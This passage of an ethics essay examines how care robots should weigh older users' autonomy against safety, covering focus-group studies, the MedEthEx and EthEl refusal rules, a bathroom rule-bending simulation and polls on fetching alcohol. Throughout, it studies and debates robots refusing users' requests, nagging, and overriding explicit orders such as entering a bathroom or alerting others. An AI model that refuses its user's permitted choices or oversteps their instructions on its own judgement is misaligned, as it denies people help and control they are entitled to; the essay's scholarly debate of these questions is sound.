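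Participants also reasoned from the robot's role. A servant does as it is told, so a robot servant should bring Marie her water. A nurse would not suggest a game of poker, so perhaps a robot nurse should not offer one either. Jenkins and Draper, who studied the same discussions in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (2015), noticed that participants tended to switch to whichever role best supported their intuitions. The roles therefore do little to justify people's verdicts, though they help explain them.

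Others assumed that the user had agreed to the robot's behaviour before it arrived, so Marie ought to cooperate with it. Some would let the provider take the robot back if she did not. This argument depends largely on how freely she agreed. One older British participant thought Marie should pay attention to the robot, but assumed that nobody had threatened her with a care home. A family carer in another British group wanted users to sign that they accepted the robot instead of going into a care home. Such a signature mainly shows that the person wants to stay at home. Taking the robot back would also penalise Marie too broadly, because she would lose her reminders and fetched drinks along with the walks she dislikes. Draper and colleagues suggest dividing these functions among simpler devices, so that she could refuse one and keep the rest.

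Older people, family carers and paid carers differed mainly in what they would do if no agreement could satisfy everyone. Older people tended to think the user's wishes should then prevail. Family carers relied on persuasion and accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers preferred to negotiate and conceded less. One paid carer told an imaginary Louis that alerts were "the bare minimum" if he wanted support to stay at home. Paid carers also pointed out that they have to share limited time fairly among their clients, so an hour spent on one person's avoidable emergency makes them late for the next client.

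### Alerts after a fall

Falls were the main exception to the priority of autonomy. The main view in every group was that the robot should call for help after a fall even if the user had told it not to. Participants found it odd that a robot carer could be present and do nothing. They softened the rule by giving Louis time to get up first, and one Dutch carer suggested sounding the alarm only after he had spent ten minutes in the same spot. He might also choose whom the robot contacts, but most participants would not let him switch the alert off completely.

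This goes further than the original ranking, under which a robot should not normally report on its user to outsiders without permission. Draper and Sorell concluded that safety might matter more than they had supposed. The delay does a lot to reconcile the two sides, because Louis objects to relatives rushing round after every fall when he can usually get up, and a delayed alert would spare him most of those visits. It would still override his wishes when he stays down. Participants did not agree on how long the robot should wait, and spoke vaguely of the point at which he would come to harm.

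Participants allowed Louis more freedom over money. Many said he could spend his own as he liked, though some would limit his gambling to what he could afford, since he could lose his house if he fell into debt. Participants also disagreed about replacing his walking sticks with a frame. Some accepted it because he could still walk, while others thought his relatives should have asked a doctor.

### When prompting becomes coercion

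Participants generally accepted a robot that reminds people to take their medicine. They were more doubtful about one that pushes exercise or discourages smoking, and many disliked the attempt to change Nina's manners. Draper and Sorell suggest that participants saw this last intervention as changing who she was.

A French family carer saw an advantage in a robot that can work ten hours a day without minding, but its stamina made some participants uneasy. A robot that never tires can repeat a request until the user gives in from exhaustion, and participants regarded that as coercion. *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey* (Bedaf, Draper and colleagues, 2016) quotes a British participant in the older people's groups who claimed an adult's right "not to put up with being nagged at". The timing of reminders matters as well as their number. Marie welcomes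 reminders about her antibiotics, but reminders to raise her leg irritate her because she hardly ever forgets and likes to get comfortable first.

Draper and Sorell therefore prefer a persuasive robot to a persistent one, since persuasion gives people reasons they can accept or reject. They add that friendly encouragement can also fail to take an adult seriously. Offering to walk with someone who is afraid of tripping in the park addresses that fear, but offering to get wet with someone who dislikes walking in the rain ignores their reason and treats them like a stubborn child. Many participants doubted that a robot could tell such reasons apart, and wanted a person to do the persuading.

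The robot puts much more pressure on Nina, because it withholds help. Some participants approved because they thought better manners would bring her daughter back or that rudeness is always wrong. Among the older people, the Dutch groups were the most inclined to expect politeness even towards a machine. Other participants objected that the stroke might have caused her behaviour, or that she could safely take her anger out on a robot because it has no feelings. The most practical objection was that a robot might mistake an urgent request for a rude one.

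*Using Robots to Modify Demanding or Impolite Behavior of Older People* (Draper and Sorell, 2014) defends the refusal if it is part of a rehabilitation plan that Nina has accepted. Physiotherapists also push patients through discomfort to help them recover, and the robot is there to support Nina's rehabilitation as well as to obey her. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a patient can usually stop an exercise that hurts, whereas Nina is demanding a change to the programme and not getting it. Her shouting also doesn't injure the robot. Draper and Sorell concede that standing up to Nina is arguably a job for her daughter and cleaners.

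### What the focus groups can establish

The study is large for qualitative research, but it cannot show how common any of these opinions is. Draper and Sorell wrote the scenarios to bring out conflicts between their six values, and then searched the transcripts for those values. They admit that this almost certainly biased the results. Participants raised no entirely new values, but this is therefore weak support for the list. A scenario in which the robot expressed affection, or had to serve two people in one home, might have brought out others.

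The sample has problems too. Many participants came from the project's own user panels, Bedaf and colleagues report that 79% were women, and some groups had a dominant speaker. The team translated only some of the French and Dutch transcripts in full. The older participants in Birmingham knew the robot only from a short video. The support for fall alerts is more informative than the general agreement with the six values, because participants departed from the ranking when they supported the alerts. But they were mostly deciding for Louis, and someone who wants an alarm for him might refuse one in their own home.

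### Limiting autonomy now to protect it later

Jenkins and Draper conclude that carers may limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. They state this only briefly. It resembles the argument for overruling the woman in the kitchen to keep her out of a nursing home, where she might have less control over her life.

This argument seems to fit Marie well. If she stays in her chair, her ulcers may not heal, her legs may weaken, and she may have to move to a home where other people decide when she gets up. Bedaf and colleagues warn that if a robot does too much, it could widen the gap between what its user can do and what living alone requires. Their participants still tended to favour her autonomy.

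Refusing to fetch Marie's water helps her only if she then walks to the kitchen, and several participants feared that she would stay where she was and become dehydrated. Bedaf and colleagues accept that the robot would eventually have to give in. Once Marie learned this, she could wait for the robot to bring the water.

Even if the refusal gets her to walk, it might protect her independence more than her autonomy. A woman who can no longer reach the kitchen can still decide what she drinks and who brings it. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that weaker legs would leave her with less control over her life. One possible reason is that she could have to move into an institution with a fixed routine, but the scenario does not specify how likely that is or how much a few walks to the kitchen would reduce the risk.

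Gentler measures could also address Marie's two reasons for staying in her chair, discomfort and fear. Her nurse could look for ways to ease the discomfort, and a robot that steadied her as she walked might reduce the fear. Firmer prompting might help too. One older participant, who had spent four months in a chair, said that people need a lot of persuasion to get up when they know it will hurt. The nurse also needs accurate information, because she believes Marie is walking more and may draw the wrong conclusion from the slow healing. A British paid carer suggested that Marie and the nurse look at the robot's record together. Draper and Sorell would require Marie's consent for that, so that she stays as free to mislead her nurse as patients without robots are.

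The argument is stronger in Louis's case. A delayed alert takes one decision away from him while he cannot get up, and it could spare him hours in the cold, an infection and days in bed under his relatives' supervision. He may therefore keep much more control than he loses. But predicting that he will have more choices later does not refute his claim that this one should be respected.

### What carers can ask for

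So far the case for alerts has rested on what is good for Louis, but his relatives' interests also matter. Sorell and Draper consider the objection that their ranking is too individualistic, because it protects older people from interference by carers but leaves out the hard work and sacrifice that caring involves. On this view, the more a person's choices limit other people's lives, the less that person's autonomy should count. An older person who depended heavily on relatives would then have less freedom to risk an injury, and the robot might report more to the family.

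Sorell and Draper reply that autonomous older people do not necessarily overburden their carers. They add that their robot is for people with moderate physical disability and nearly intact minds, so the trade-off between autonomy and high dependence does not arise. Carers who want a veto should generally have to justify it, which is a sensible default. But limiting the robot to this group does not remove the problem. Louis belongs to the group, and one bad fall took up several days of his daughters-in-law's time.

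Draper and Sorell later gave more weight to carers' interests. They argue that people who rely on the good will of others have a reason not to make avoidable demands on them, and that carers' interests should play some part in negotiations before the robot arrives. Jenkins and Draper hold that a carer's interest may sometimes come first. In their example, a relative's interest in not inheriting financial problems outweighs a trivial interest in online gambling. However, the scenario does not establish that Louis is in debt, and several paid carers suspected that his family might be protecting an inheritance. Draper and Sorell doubt that limiting his spending to protect an inheritance is compatible with care given out of good will.

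A carer's burden can justify giving less help. Louis's daughters-in-law may tell him that they will not sit with him after another fall that an alert would have made less serious. It is harder to see how their burden justifies reprogramming his robot against his will, especially if he could send the alert to a call centre and pay for the extra care himself. If he has no such alternative and expects them to come anyway, they have a much stronger claim to an alert, but still no claim to block the poker site.

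Participants also asked which relatives should decide. Several said it should be Louis's sons rather than his daughters-in-law, because the sons are his children or because he would listen to them. But the daughters-in-law do most of the work described in the scenario, so if the burden of care earns a relative a say, they have the stronger claim. Jenkins and Draper see a related danger in customisable robots, since a domineering relative could take over the settings.

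### The same conflict in a nursing home

More recently, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied plans for a robot that would find residents of a Swiss nursing home, remind them of therapy appointments and guide them there. They recruited five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, participants explained what mattered to them at each stage of the robot's task and picked the three most important values from a set of 14 cards. The researchers also held two focus groups and showed residents a real robot in one of them.

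Every group held that a resident's refusal of therapy must be respected. Everyone except the residents wanted the robot to encourage the resident before accepting a refusal, and one therapist said that staff always try at least twice. Staff and relatives saw attendance as part of good care, so by accepting a refusal they were putting the resident's autonomy above their own idea of good care. Caregivers and therapists also wanted the robot to tell them about a refusal so that they could step in.

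Residents and caregivers disagreed about the walk back. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone, one of them to avoid burdening the robot. Caregivers worried about accidents and about having to search for people who got lost, and one said that "in this case, safety comes first". That caregiver was talking about residents who cannot judge the danger, so the remark does not show that safety should outweigh the decision of a resident who can, which is the case Sorell and Draper's ranking covers.

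Participants mentioned safety more often than autonomy, but that does not show they ranked safety higher. Zhong and Schmiedel point out that autonomy came up mostly when a resident refused therapy, while safety mattered throughout the journey. Five residents of one home are also too few to represent nursing homes in general.

Across the two studies, though, participants were willing to let Marie sit still and residents skip therapy, but many objected when the danger was a fall. Sudden harm leaves less time to reconsider, which is a good reason for an alarm. But refusing exercise isn't necessarily less serious, since months of missed therapy could do as much damage as a fall.

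Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that the robot discuss the walk back with the resident, accept his decision and notify staff. As with Louis's delayed alert, the person can act but someone else finds out, and Zhong and Schmiedel warn that residents may come to feel that staff are watching them through the robot. The notification also leaves the member of staff who receives it to decide whether to intervene. If she hurries down the corridor and takes the resident's arm, the robot's acceptance of his decision will make little difference to him.

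## A medication robot whose user refuses the dose

When a robot notifies a carer, a person takes over the decision, but a designer has already decided when the robot will notify them. Researchers have programmed this timing in detail for one everyday case, a user refusing a dose of medicine.

Suppose a robot tells Edith, who is 80 and lives alone, that it is time for her tablet, and she says she does not want it. The robot can accept her refusal, remind her again later or notify her doctor. Accepting her refusal respects her decision but may leave her ill. A reminder gives her a chance to reconsider but also puts some pressure on her. Notifying the doctor does not force her to take the tablet, but it reveals what she did at home and involves someone with far more influence over her than the robot has.

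### Learning a rule from four patients

Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, wanted machines to make such choices by an explicit ethical rule. With Chris Armen, they built MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers whether to accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), they used three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles, leaving out justice, and treated each as a duty that a stronger duty can override.

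An ethicist scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Accepting a refusal scores −2 on avoiding harm if the refusal will probably lead to severe harm that treatment could have prevented. Trying again always scores −1 on respect for autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise. A fully autonomous refusal rests on sufficient understanding and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear.

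The program learned from four cases on which the team thought ethicists agreed. The numbers below are the score for trying again minus the score for accepting the refusal, so a positive number favours trying again.

| Patient | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
| Refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms, because of a false rumour about its safety | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
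| Refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, having convinced himself he has no cancer | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
| Refuses simple surgery on a facial growth, out of depression about being an outcast | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

A learning program then searched for a rule that gave all four answers. It started by assuming that every action is better than every other, and added conditions until the wrong answers disappeared. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the differences in harm, benefit and autonomy, as in the table. For this choice the rule comes down to trying again if

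*a* ≥ −2, and either *h* ≥ 1 or *b* ≥ 3.

The worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would do any harm or lose a large benefit. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two kinds of refusal give 18 possible cases. Under the rule, the worker accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals, even deadly ones, and challenges seven of the other nine. The rule also matched the ethicists' view of the 14 cases that the program had not been given.

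No fixed set of weights could do the same. The rule challenges a refusal that is not fully autonomous when *h* = 2 and *b* = 0, so a point of harm would have to weigh more than a point of autonomy. But then the four points of harm in the religious patient's case would outweigh his three points of autonomy, and the worker would have to keep pressing him. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, the philosophical essay from which Edith takes her name, explains the approach by adding up the scores. In the religious case, that method favors trying again over accepting by 3 to −2, but the ethicists wanted the worker to accept the refusal.

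### Harm that grows while the robot waits

The Andersons' next system, EthEl, uses the rule to decide when to remind a patient and when to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. The doctor enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The doctor also enters the most good the drug could do and the hours until that benefit is lost. EthEl uses these figures to raise the scores for harm and benefit as time passes.

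If Edith refuses a painkiller for a mild headache, the doctor's entries show that missing the dose will cause no harm but that she will have lost some benefit after four hours. At that point, notifying the doctor scores 0 on harm, +1 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, while staying silent scores 0, −1 and +1. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives *h* = 0, *b* = 2 and *a* = −2. Since *b* never reaches 3, EthEl accepts her refusal and does not notify the doctor.

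Now suppose the tablet prevents seizures, and the doctor specifies that missing it will cause considerable harm after eight hours. If the harm rises steadily and EthEl counts only whole levels, the harm reaches level 1 after four hours. At that point, notifying the doctor scores +1 on harm and not notifying scores −1, so *h* = 2 and EthEl contacts the doctor. If the doctor had entered four hours instead of eight, EthEl would have contacted the doctor after two hours.

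Both examples assume that Edith's refusal is not fully autonomous. If it is, *a* = −3 and the robot following the rule leaves her alone in both cases. However, the doctor enters nothing about her reasons for refusing. A health worker using MedEthEx can talk to the patient and answer the program's questions about her, but EthEl has to assume an answer before the patient has refused anything.

Reminders can also become a burden before the robot notifies anyone. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* describes a hypothetical case in which EthEl reminds Edith every five minutes for two hours. Many of the older people who discussed Marie's walks would have called those two dozen reminders nagging.

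### The later eldercare robot

Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* describes a more general method, in which a program, GenEth, works out the relevant duties and their scales in dialogue with an ethicist. For medication reminders, GenEth produced shorter scales, with harm and autonomy running only from −1 to +1, and a new rule under which the robot notifies someone if *h* ≥ 1 or *b* ≥ 3, whatever the effect on autonomy. A further clause covers notifications that reduce autonomy only slightly.

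The new rule gives the same results for Edith's two tablets, but a fully autonomous refusal no longer prevents a notification. MedEthEx would leave the religious patient alone, while a robot with the new rule would send for a nurse. The first notification is defensible, and a soft paternalist could approve of it, because the nurse can find out whether he understands the danger and then accept his decision. But the robot's scoring doesn't account for a refusal that the nurse has already discussed with him, so it would send for her again at the next dose.

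Anderson and Anderson illustrate the rule with an imagined robot, ETHEL, in an assisted living facility. It reminds a resident to take a drug that would make him more comfortable, but he is in a conversation and says he will take it later. ETHEL accepts this and continues its rounds. It returns when he will soon be in a lot of pain without the drug, according to the doctor. When the resident ignores it, ETHEL explains the problem, gets no answer and tells a nurse.

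In this story, the resident postpones the drug once and then fails to reply, but he never refuses it. Notifying a nurse is easier to justify for him than for Edith, because his silence may mean that he has not heard or is already unwell. A robot should record a clear "no" separately from silence, and wait longer before notifying a nurse after a "no".

Anderson and Anderson ran a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and believed it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) applied the approach to a simulated robot and a real one. The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient, look for tasks, engage with the patient, warn a patient who does not comply, or notify an overseer. It scores these actions on seven duties, which include keeping commitments and preventing long immobility,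 and carries out the one that ranks highest. A warning scores −1 on autonomy and a notification −2, so the designers treat notifying an overseer as the more serious intrusion.

### The refused pill and the bathroom door

*A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2022) proposes seven scenarios in which values conflict, as a way to compare robots before a care home buys one. The scenarios draw on the research literature and on informal talks with care workers, older patients and relatives. The paper does not give a correct answer to each. Ramanayake and Nallur want designers to choose the robot's behaviour deliberately, so that it surprises nobody, and they warn that handling all seven scenarios does not make a robot ethical.

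If a user refuses a pill and missing the dose could be fatal, they suggest that the robot repeat the reminder a few times and then alert a carer or doctor, unless its designers always put autonomy first. If the pill is a painkiller, the robot could accept the refusal. They add that the robot might always put well-being first for a patient who cannot make decisions, for instance because of dementia. That example is too broad, because a person with dementia may still be able to decide about a painkiller. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* reports that nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment, and treats them as likely users of medication reminders. A single setting for all "impaired" users would be wrong for many of them.

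In another scenario, a monitoring robot follows its user around the home, and she tells it to stay out of the bathroom. If it obeys, it cannot see whether she has fallen. It might wait until she has been inside for an unusually long time and then go in to check. How long it waits could depend on her health and any earlier falls.

Ramanayake and Nallur simulated this dilemma in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*. Pro-social rule bending means breaking a rule to help someone. Their robot has fixed rules, such as obeying an order to stay out of a room. It also scores each possible action for autonomy, well-being and the robot's availability, which depends on its battery. It then looks up expert opinions on the most similar stored cases and may set a rule aside. An experienced care practitioner checked the stored opinions. The designers also give the robot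 a "character" by weighting the three values from 1 to 10. Here they chose 9 for well-being and 3 each for autonomy and availability.

They compared it with a robot that always follows the rules and with a utilitarian robot that picks the action with the highest total score. The simulated resident usually spends about 10 minutes in the bathroom, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. Each simulation step represents 30 seconds.

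| Situation | Rule-following robot | Utilitarian robot | Rule-bending robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident comes out after 10 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| Resident never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
| Resident comes out after 20 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
| Resident has had three earlier emergencies | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

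In a fifth test, the robot's battery was nearly empty. The utilitarian robot left to recharge at once, while the rule-bending robot stayed near the resident until step 26 and returned to check after charging.

The rule-bending robot does best if the resident has collapsed, because it enters about 21 minutes into the simulation, while the utilitarian robot takes more than two hours. But when the resident is merely slow, it intrudes on her unnecessarily, as Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge. A robot that cannot see through the door cannot tell these cases apart, so any rule that sends it in at that point to rescue a collapsed resident will also make it intrude on a slow one.

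The utilitarian robot waits so long because of the scores its designers chose. Obeying the resident scores +1 for autonomy and disobeying scores −0.7. Going in means disobeying, but it scores +0.7 for well-being, so its total is 0, leaving aside the battery, which affects both options equally. Staying out scores 1 + *W*, where *W* is the resident's well-being score. As time passes, *W* falls towards −1, so the total for staying out approaches 0 but never drops below it. The robot therefore goes in only when the two totals are almost indistinguishable. If disobeying scored −0.5 instead, the same formulas would have the robot enter about 33 minutes after it lost sight of a healthy resident. The experiment therefore does not show that utilitarian robots are slow to help, because a small change in an arbitrary number can greatly alter how long a resident behind a bathroom door waits.

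The simulation also omits an obvious option, which is to knock and ask whether the resident is all right, as a human carer would. The robot can only wait, go in or recharge. An answer would show whether she needed help without anyone seeing her undressed, and silence would be a much better reason to go in than her taking a long time to wash. Many apparent conflicts between autonomy and well-being arise partly because the robot has so few actions to choose from.

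Because the robot's character is adjustable, people can inspect and change how it ranks values. Ramanayake and Nallur leave the ranking to whichever person or organisation is authorised to set up the robot, so a care home could choose it without asking the resident.

### Measuring autonomy by the amount of help

A robot may also affect autonomy when the user wants to take her medicine but struggles to organise it. In 2016, Jason Wilson, Linda Tickle-Degnen and Matthias Scheutz designed a social robot to help people sort their tablets into a grid. The robot gives graded help, offering only as much as the person needs for the next step.

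Wilson and Tickle-Degnen (2018), in *Towards a Computational Model of Dignity to Guide Autonomous Assistive Robots*, used this task to propose a measure of the user's autonomy:

autonomy = (*c* − |need − assistance|) / *c*

Need is how much help the person requires, assistance is how much the robot gives, and *c* is the greatest possible gap between them. The robot estimates need from the person's progress, the time since she last made any, and signs such as a request or a confused look. The levels of assistance come from a manual for occupational therapists and run from 1 (a few supportive words) to 9 (doing the whole task), so *c* is 8.

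Suppose Edith puts a blue pill in the wrong compartment and her need is 2. The robot might say that it thinks she has made a mistake. This remark is also level 2, so the formula gives (8 − 0)/8 = 1. If she hesitates and looks at the robot, her need may rise to 3. Repeating the vague remark would then give (8 − 1)/8 = 0.875, so the robot should suggest where to move the pill.

Now suppose her need is 5. The score is (8 − 3)/8 = 0.625 whether the robot offers level 2 help or offers level 8 and takes over most of the sorting. But at level 2 she is stuck, while at level 8 she loses control of a task she could partly have done herself. She can probably fix the first problem by asking for more help, but the second may leave her less practised at managing her own medicine. A robot guided only by this score could not distinguish between the two errors. Designers could at least record whether the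 robot gave too little or too much help, and ask each user which error bothers her more.

A deeper problem is that the formula doesn't account for refusal. If Edith tells the robot to be quiet while it estimates her need at 3, level 3 help still earns a perfect score. The formula therefore measures how well the help fits the task, which is closer to supporting her independence than to respecting her decisions. The rule for choosing an action also seems to contain an error. As printed, it minimises need minus assistance without taking the absolute value, so it would always select the most help available.

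Wilson (2022), in *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots*, gives a broader definition that includes choice, control and identity as well as independence. He draws three requirements for a robot from this and from earlier work on graded help:

- It should recognise the person's needs, goals and preferences.
- It should adapt its help to that person.
- It should explain what it intends to do and why.

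Wilson's own design, Assist, listens to the user's speech and tracks her gaze. It distinguishes five levels of need. The lowest is "flow", when the robot should not interrupt, and the highest is when the user realises she needs information from someone else. It offers four levels of help, ranging from supportive words to gestures. If Edith glances back and forth between the robot and the grid, for example, she may want confirmation but not instructions. Her preferences can also change the robot's plan, so it need not steer her towards a sorting method she dislikes.

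Wilson warns that perfect help at every step would leave the user few choices, and he says designers still need ways to measure whether such a robot supports autonomy. The third requirement is the most useful when a user refuses a dose. A robot that explains "this tablet prevents seizures, and I will call your doctor at noon" gives Edith a reason to reconsider, a chance to object, and a chance to correct a mistake about which tablet she is refusing.

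### Whose numbers, and whose reasons

Some critics think that ethics cannot be put into numbers. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* illustrates the objection with a man who arrives fifteen minutes late for a friend's wedding and offers him fifteen dollars to make up for it. The essay replies that patients also hesitate when a doctor asks them to rate their pain from 1 to 10, but can usually give a number. This is a fair answer to the general objection, but the Andersons' system, EthEl, gives the patient less say than the pain scale does, because the doctor, rather than Edith, decides how bad it would be for her to miss her tablet.

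More importantly, the numbers can hide a contested ranking. Under the later rule, a one-point difference in harm is enough for a notification, while benefit requires a three-point difference. The outcome therefore depends on whether a missed painkiller counts as a harm or a lost benefit. In the headache example, I treated relief as a modest benefit, so the robot stayed silent.

ETHEL's designers treated impending pain as harm, so their robot fetched a nurse. Both descriptions are reasonable, but nobody has asked the patient which one fits.

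A written rule has an advantage over a carer's unspoken habits because people can examine it. Anderson and Anderson point out that a robot can show the clause behind its decision and the training cases that clause came from. A family that disagrees can then say which case it would have judged differently. This answers the complaint that the ranking is hidden, provided users see the rule before the robot arrives and can change it.

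Experts' agreement also cannot replace the user's consent. Anderson and Anderson argue that ethicists agree on more cases than their public disputes suggest, and that robots should stay out of any area where ethicists disagree. But the consensus used for MedEthEx came from the judgements of Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock and the team's own ethicist, and Buchanan and Brock take one side in the dispute over whether the standard for capacity should rise with the danger. The experts' rule in MedEthEx does protect the religious patient from doctors who would keep pressing him, so it limits what others may do without his consent, but the later rule has lost much of this protection.

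Edith could give her own consent when the robot arrives. She might allow it to call her doctor about the seizure tablets after four hours, but never about painkillers, and forbid it to tell her son about either. If she changes her mind while still able to decide, her new instruction should replace the old one, because otherwise the robot could use her earlier consent to overrule her.

The hardest problem is that the robot does not know why Edith refused. She may dislike the side effects, believe a false rumour or have decided that she has had enough treatment. She may also have taken the tablet already, in which case the robot could persuade her to take a double dose. MedEthEx's rule depends on this information, since whether a refusal is fully autonomous immediately decides half of its 18 cases. It is sensible to send for a person who can ask her when the danger is serious, but for minor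 drugs this would waste the carer's time and expose Edith to questions she has a right not to answer.

A robot that can hold a conversation could itself ask Edith once why she does not want the tablet. *Building a Companion* (2026) describes ElliQ, a talking robot that keeps track of its user's medications and can notify a caregiver if the user is not feeling well, but cannot access financial data even if the user asks it to. A medication robot could also combine open conversation with a fixed limit. A language model could ask the question, answer Edith's own questions and check whether she has already taken the tablet. A fixed rule that she has approved would still determine when the robot contacts the doctor.

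This division would make the decision to notify easier to inspect than if the language model made it alone. But the model's judgement of her reasons would still affect the outcome, and a fluent speaker can mention a false belief without holding it firmly, or hide a fear behind a good argument. The robot should therefore give the doctor her own words instead of a verdict on her capacity. It should also tell her beforehand that it may repeat what she says to the doctor, because she might speak more freely to a machine on her table than to anyone who could change her prescription.

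## A care robot asked to fetch alcohol

Edith refused something that would probably have helped her. A care robot poses the opposite problem when its user asks it to fetch something harmful. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) describes two users whom the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank on robot design and regulation, invented for an online poll.

Emma is 68 and an alcoholic. She is too old and unwell to fetch things or cook, so a robot does both. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking before her condition gets worse, but she tells the robot to bring her a drink. Jack is 42 and severely obese, and a recent stroke has left him unable to move the right side of his body. His doctor has advised a healthy diet to lower the risk of another stroke, but he tells his robot to bring him junk food.

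Obeying would respect each user's decision but do some harm to their health. Refusing is easier in Jack's case, because the robot can give him something else for dinner. One burger would also do him very little harm, so the argument for refusing it depends on how often he asks. Emma has no substitute for the drink, and if her body depends on alcohol, going without it could make her ill. But she is also addicted, so her request may not express what she really wants.

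### The poll and the question of ownership

The initiative received 325 responses. In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents wanted the robot to comply at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half did if someone else owned it. Most of the change was between the extreme answers, "always" and "never". Almost half of those who thought a patient's own robot should always obey said that one owned by someone else never should.

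When the initiative asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on its owner, respondents split evenly. This can be consistent with the fall of more than 25 percentage points in support for complying, because the half who said it should could easily account for a fall of that size.

The poll is weak evidence of what the public thinks. In Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision making of a care robot?*, the initiative invited readers to vote, so the respondents were people who read a robotics website and cared enough to answer. They also answered for both kinds of owner, which may have suggested that the difference should matter. In *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots* (Millar, 2016), the ethicist Jason Millar warns against treating even a clear majority as permission. He argues that if 99% of users wanted a driverless car to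 hit a child instead of sacrificing its passenger, designers would still have no moral authority to build that choice into every car.

One respondent wrote that people should be free to do what they like with their property. Owners do have a say over their machines. A hospital that lends Jack a wheelchair can ask for it back or forbid him to take it apart, but it has no right to tell him not to ride it to a burger bar. A rule based on ownership would also give the least freedom to people who cannot afford their own robot.

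Respondents may have used ownership as a clue to what Emma had agreed to. A hospital's robot sounds like part of a treatment she has accepted, while her own sounds like a household appliance. If so, what she agreed to before the robot arrived, and how freely, matters more than who owns it. It also matters who chose the settings. A son might buy the robot and let Emma set it up as she likes, so his ownership would not restrict her. But a robot she bought herself would still refuse to fetch alcohol if the manufacturer had permanently blocked it.

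Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* describes a student competition entry called Jeeves, a household robot that follows the mother's priorities and does not deliver alcohol while she is out. The rule makes sense for her children because she has authority over them. Emma's relatives have no such authority, and if they chose the same setting, they would be treating Emma as a child.

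### When declining to help is interference

When a friend refuses to pour someone a drink, that person can usually still pour it themselves. This is why people usually find it easier to justify withholding help than taking something away. But Emma's robot is there to do things she can no longer physically do, including pouring a drink.

Millar discusses a similar case. Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic who lives alone, has broken her pelvis and an arm in a fall. Her healthcare team suggests she rent a robot called C-bot so she can leave hospital early. Within a week she is asking it for more and more alcohol. One afternoon C-bot calculates that she has passed the limit in its safety profile and refuses to bring any more, which surprises and frustrates her. Millar calls this paternalism, because Mia would fetch the drink herself if she were not injured.

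His verdict depends on what Mia's situation is compared with. She has lost an option compared with her life before the fall, but not compared with being at home without a robot, since she could not have reached the bottle anyway. The comparison with her earlier life seems right for a machine that replaces lost movement. An artificial hand that blocked its user from gripping a wine glass would plainly interfere with her, even though she could grip nothing without it.

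A human carer has more room to refuse than a robot, because she may decline on grounds of conscience to take part in something she thinks harmful. A robot has no conscience, though its manufacturer might claim one, and nobody is obliged to build a robot that can open bottles. But a robot whose gripper cannot manage a corkscrew is different from one that recognises whisky and leaves it on the shelf while fetching the juice beside it. In the second case, somebody has singled out one of Emma's choices and blocked it for her own good.

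How much the refusal restricts her also depends on whether she can get the whisky another way. She loses little if a neighbour will pour it, but if she sees nobody except the robot for days, the refusal has much the same effect as locking the drinks cabinet.

Some refusals serve the user's own goals. Scientific American's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"* describes a forgetful owner who tells an elder-care robot to wash clothes that have just come out of the washing machine. The owner wants clean clothes and already has them, so the robot helps by objecting. If Emma's robot refused to fetch alcohol, it would be opposing her goal.

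Ramanayake and Nallur also mention a more extreme request, to be dropped from a balcony. The robot would still be standing in for the user's lost arms, but it should refuse, so replacing someone's arms cannot create an unlimited duty to obey. The example does little to settle Emma's case, though, because a fall from a balcony is likely to kill at once, leaving no chance to correct a mistake about what the user wanted. The robot would also do the killing itself, whereas Emma has to drink the alcohol it brings her.

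A closer parallel would be a request for a second bottle of spirits from someone who can barely speak. She is in immediate danger of poisoning, and the alcohol has already impaired her ability to decide. A robot could refuse that request without being entitled to refuse her first glass. Since decision-making capacity varies, the same request may deserve more deference at six in the evening than at midnight.

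### How people judge a robot that uses force

Forcing something on a person interferes with them much more clearly than withholding it does. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues tested how people judge a robot that forces medicine on a patient in *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2022). In their story, set in 2035, a doctor orders a nurse to make sure an unwilling patient takes a medicine. The nurse has reason to think the medicine is not absolutely necessary, and either forces the patient to take it or respects the refusal.

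Each participant read one version of the story, with either a human or a robot nurse. They then rated the nurse's conduct from 1 to 7 on ten items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane. Later experiments varied one more detail to test explanations for the results.

| Participants | Further detail varied | How far the robot scored below the human for using force |
|---|---|---|
| 135 visitors to a Finnish library | None | 0.97 points |
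| 981 people online | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
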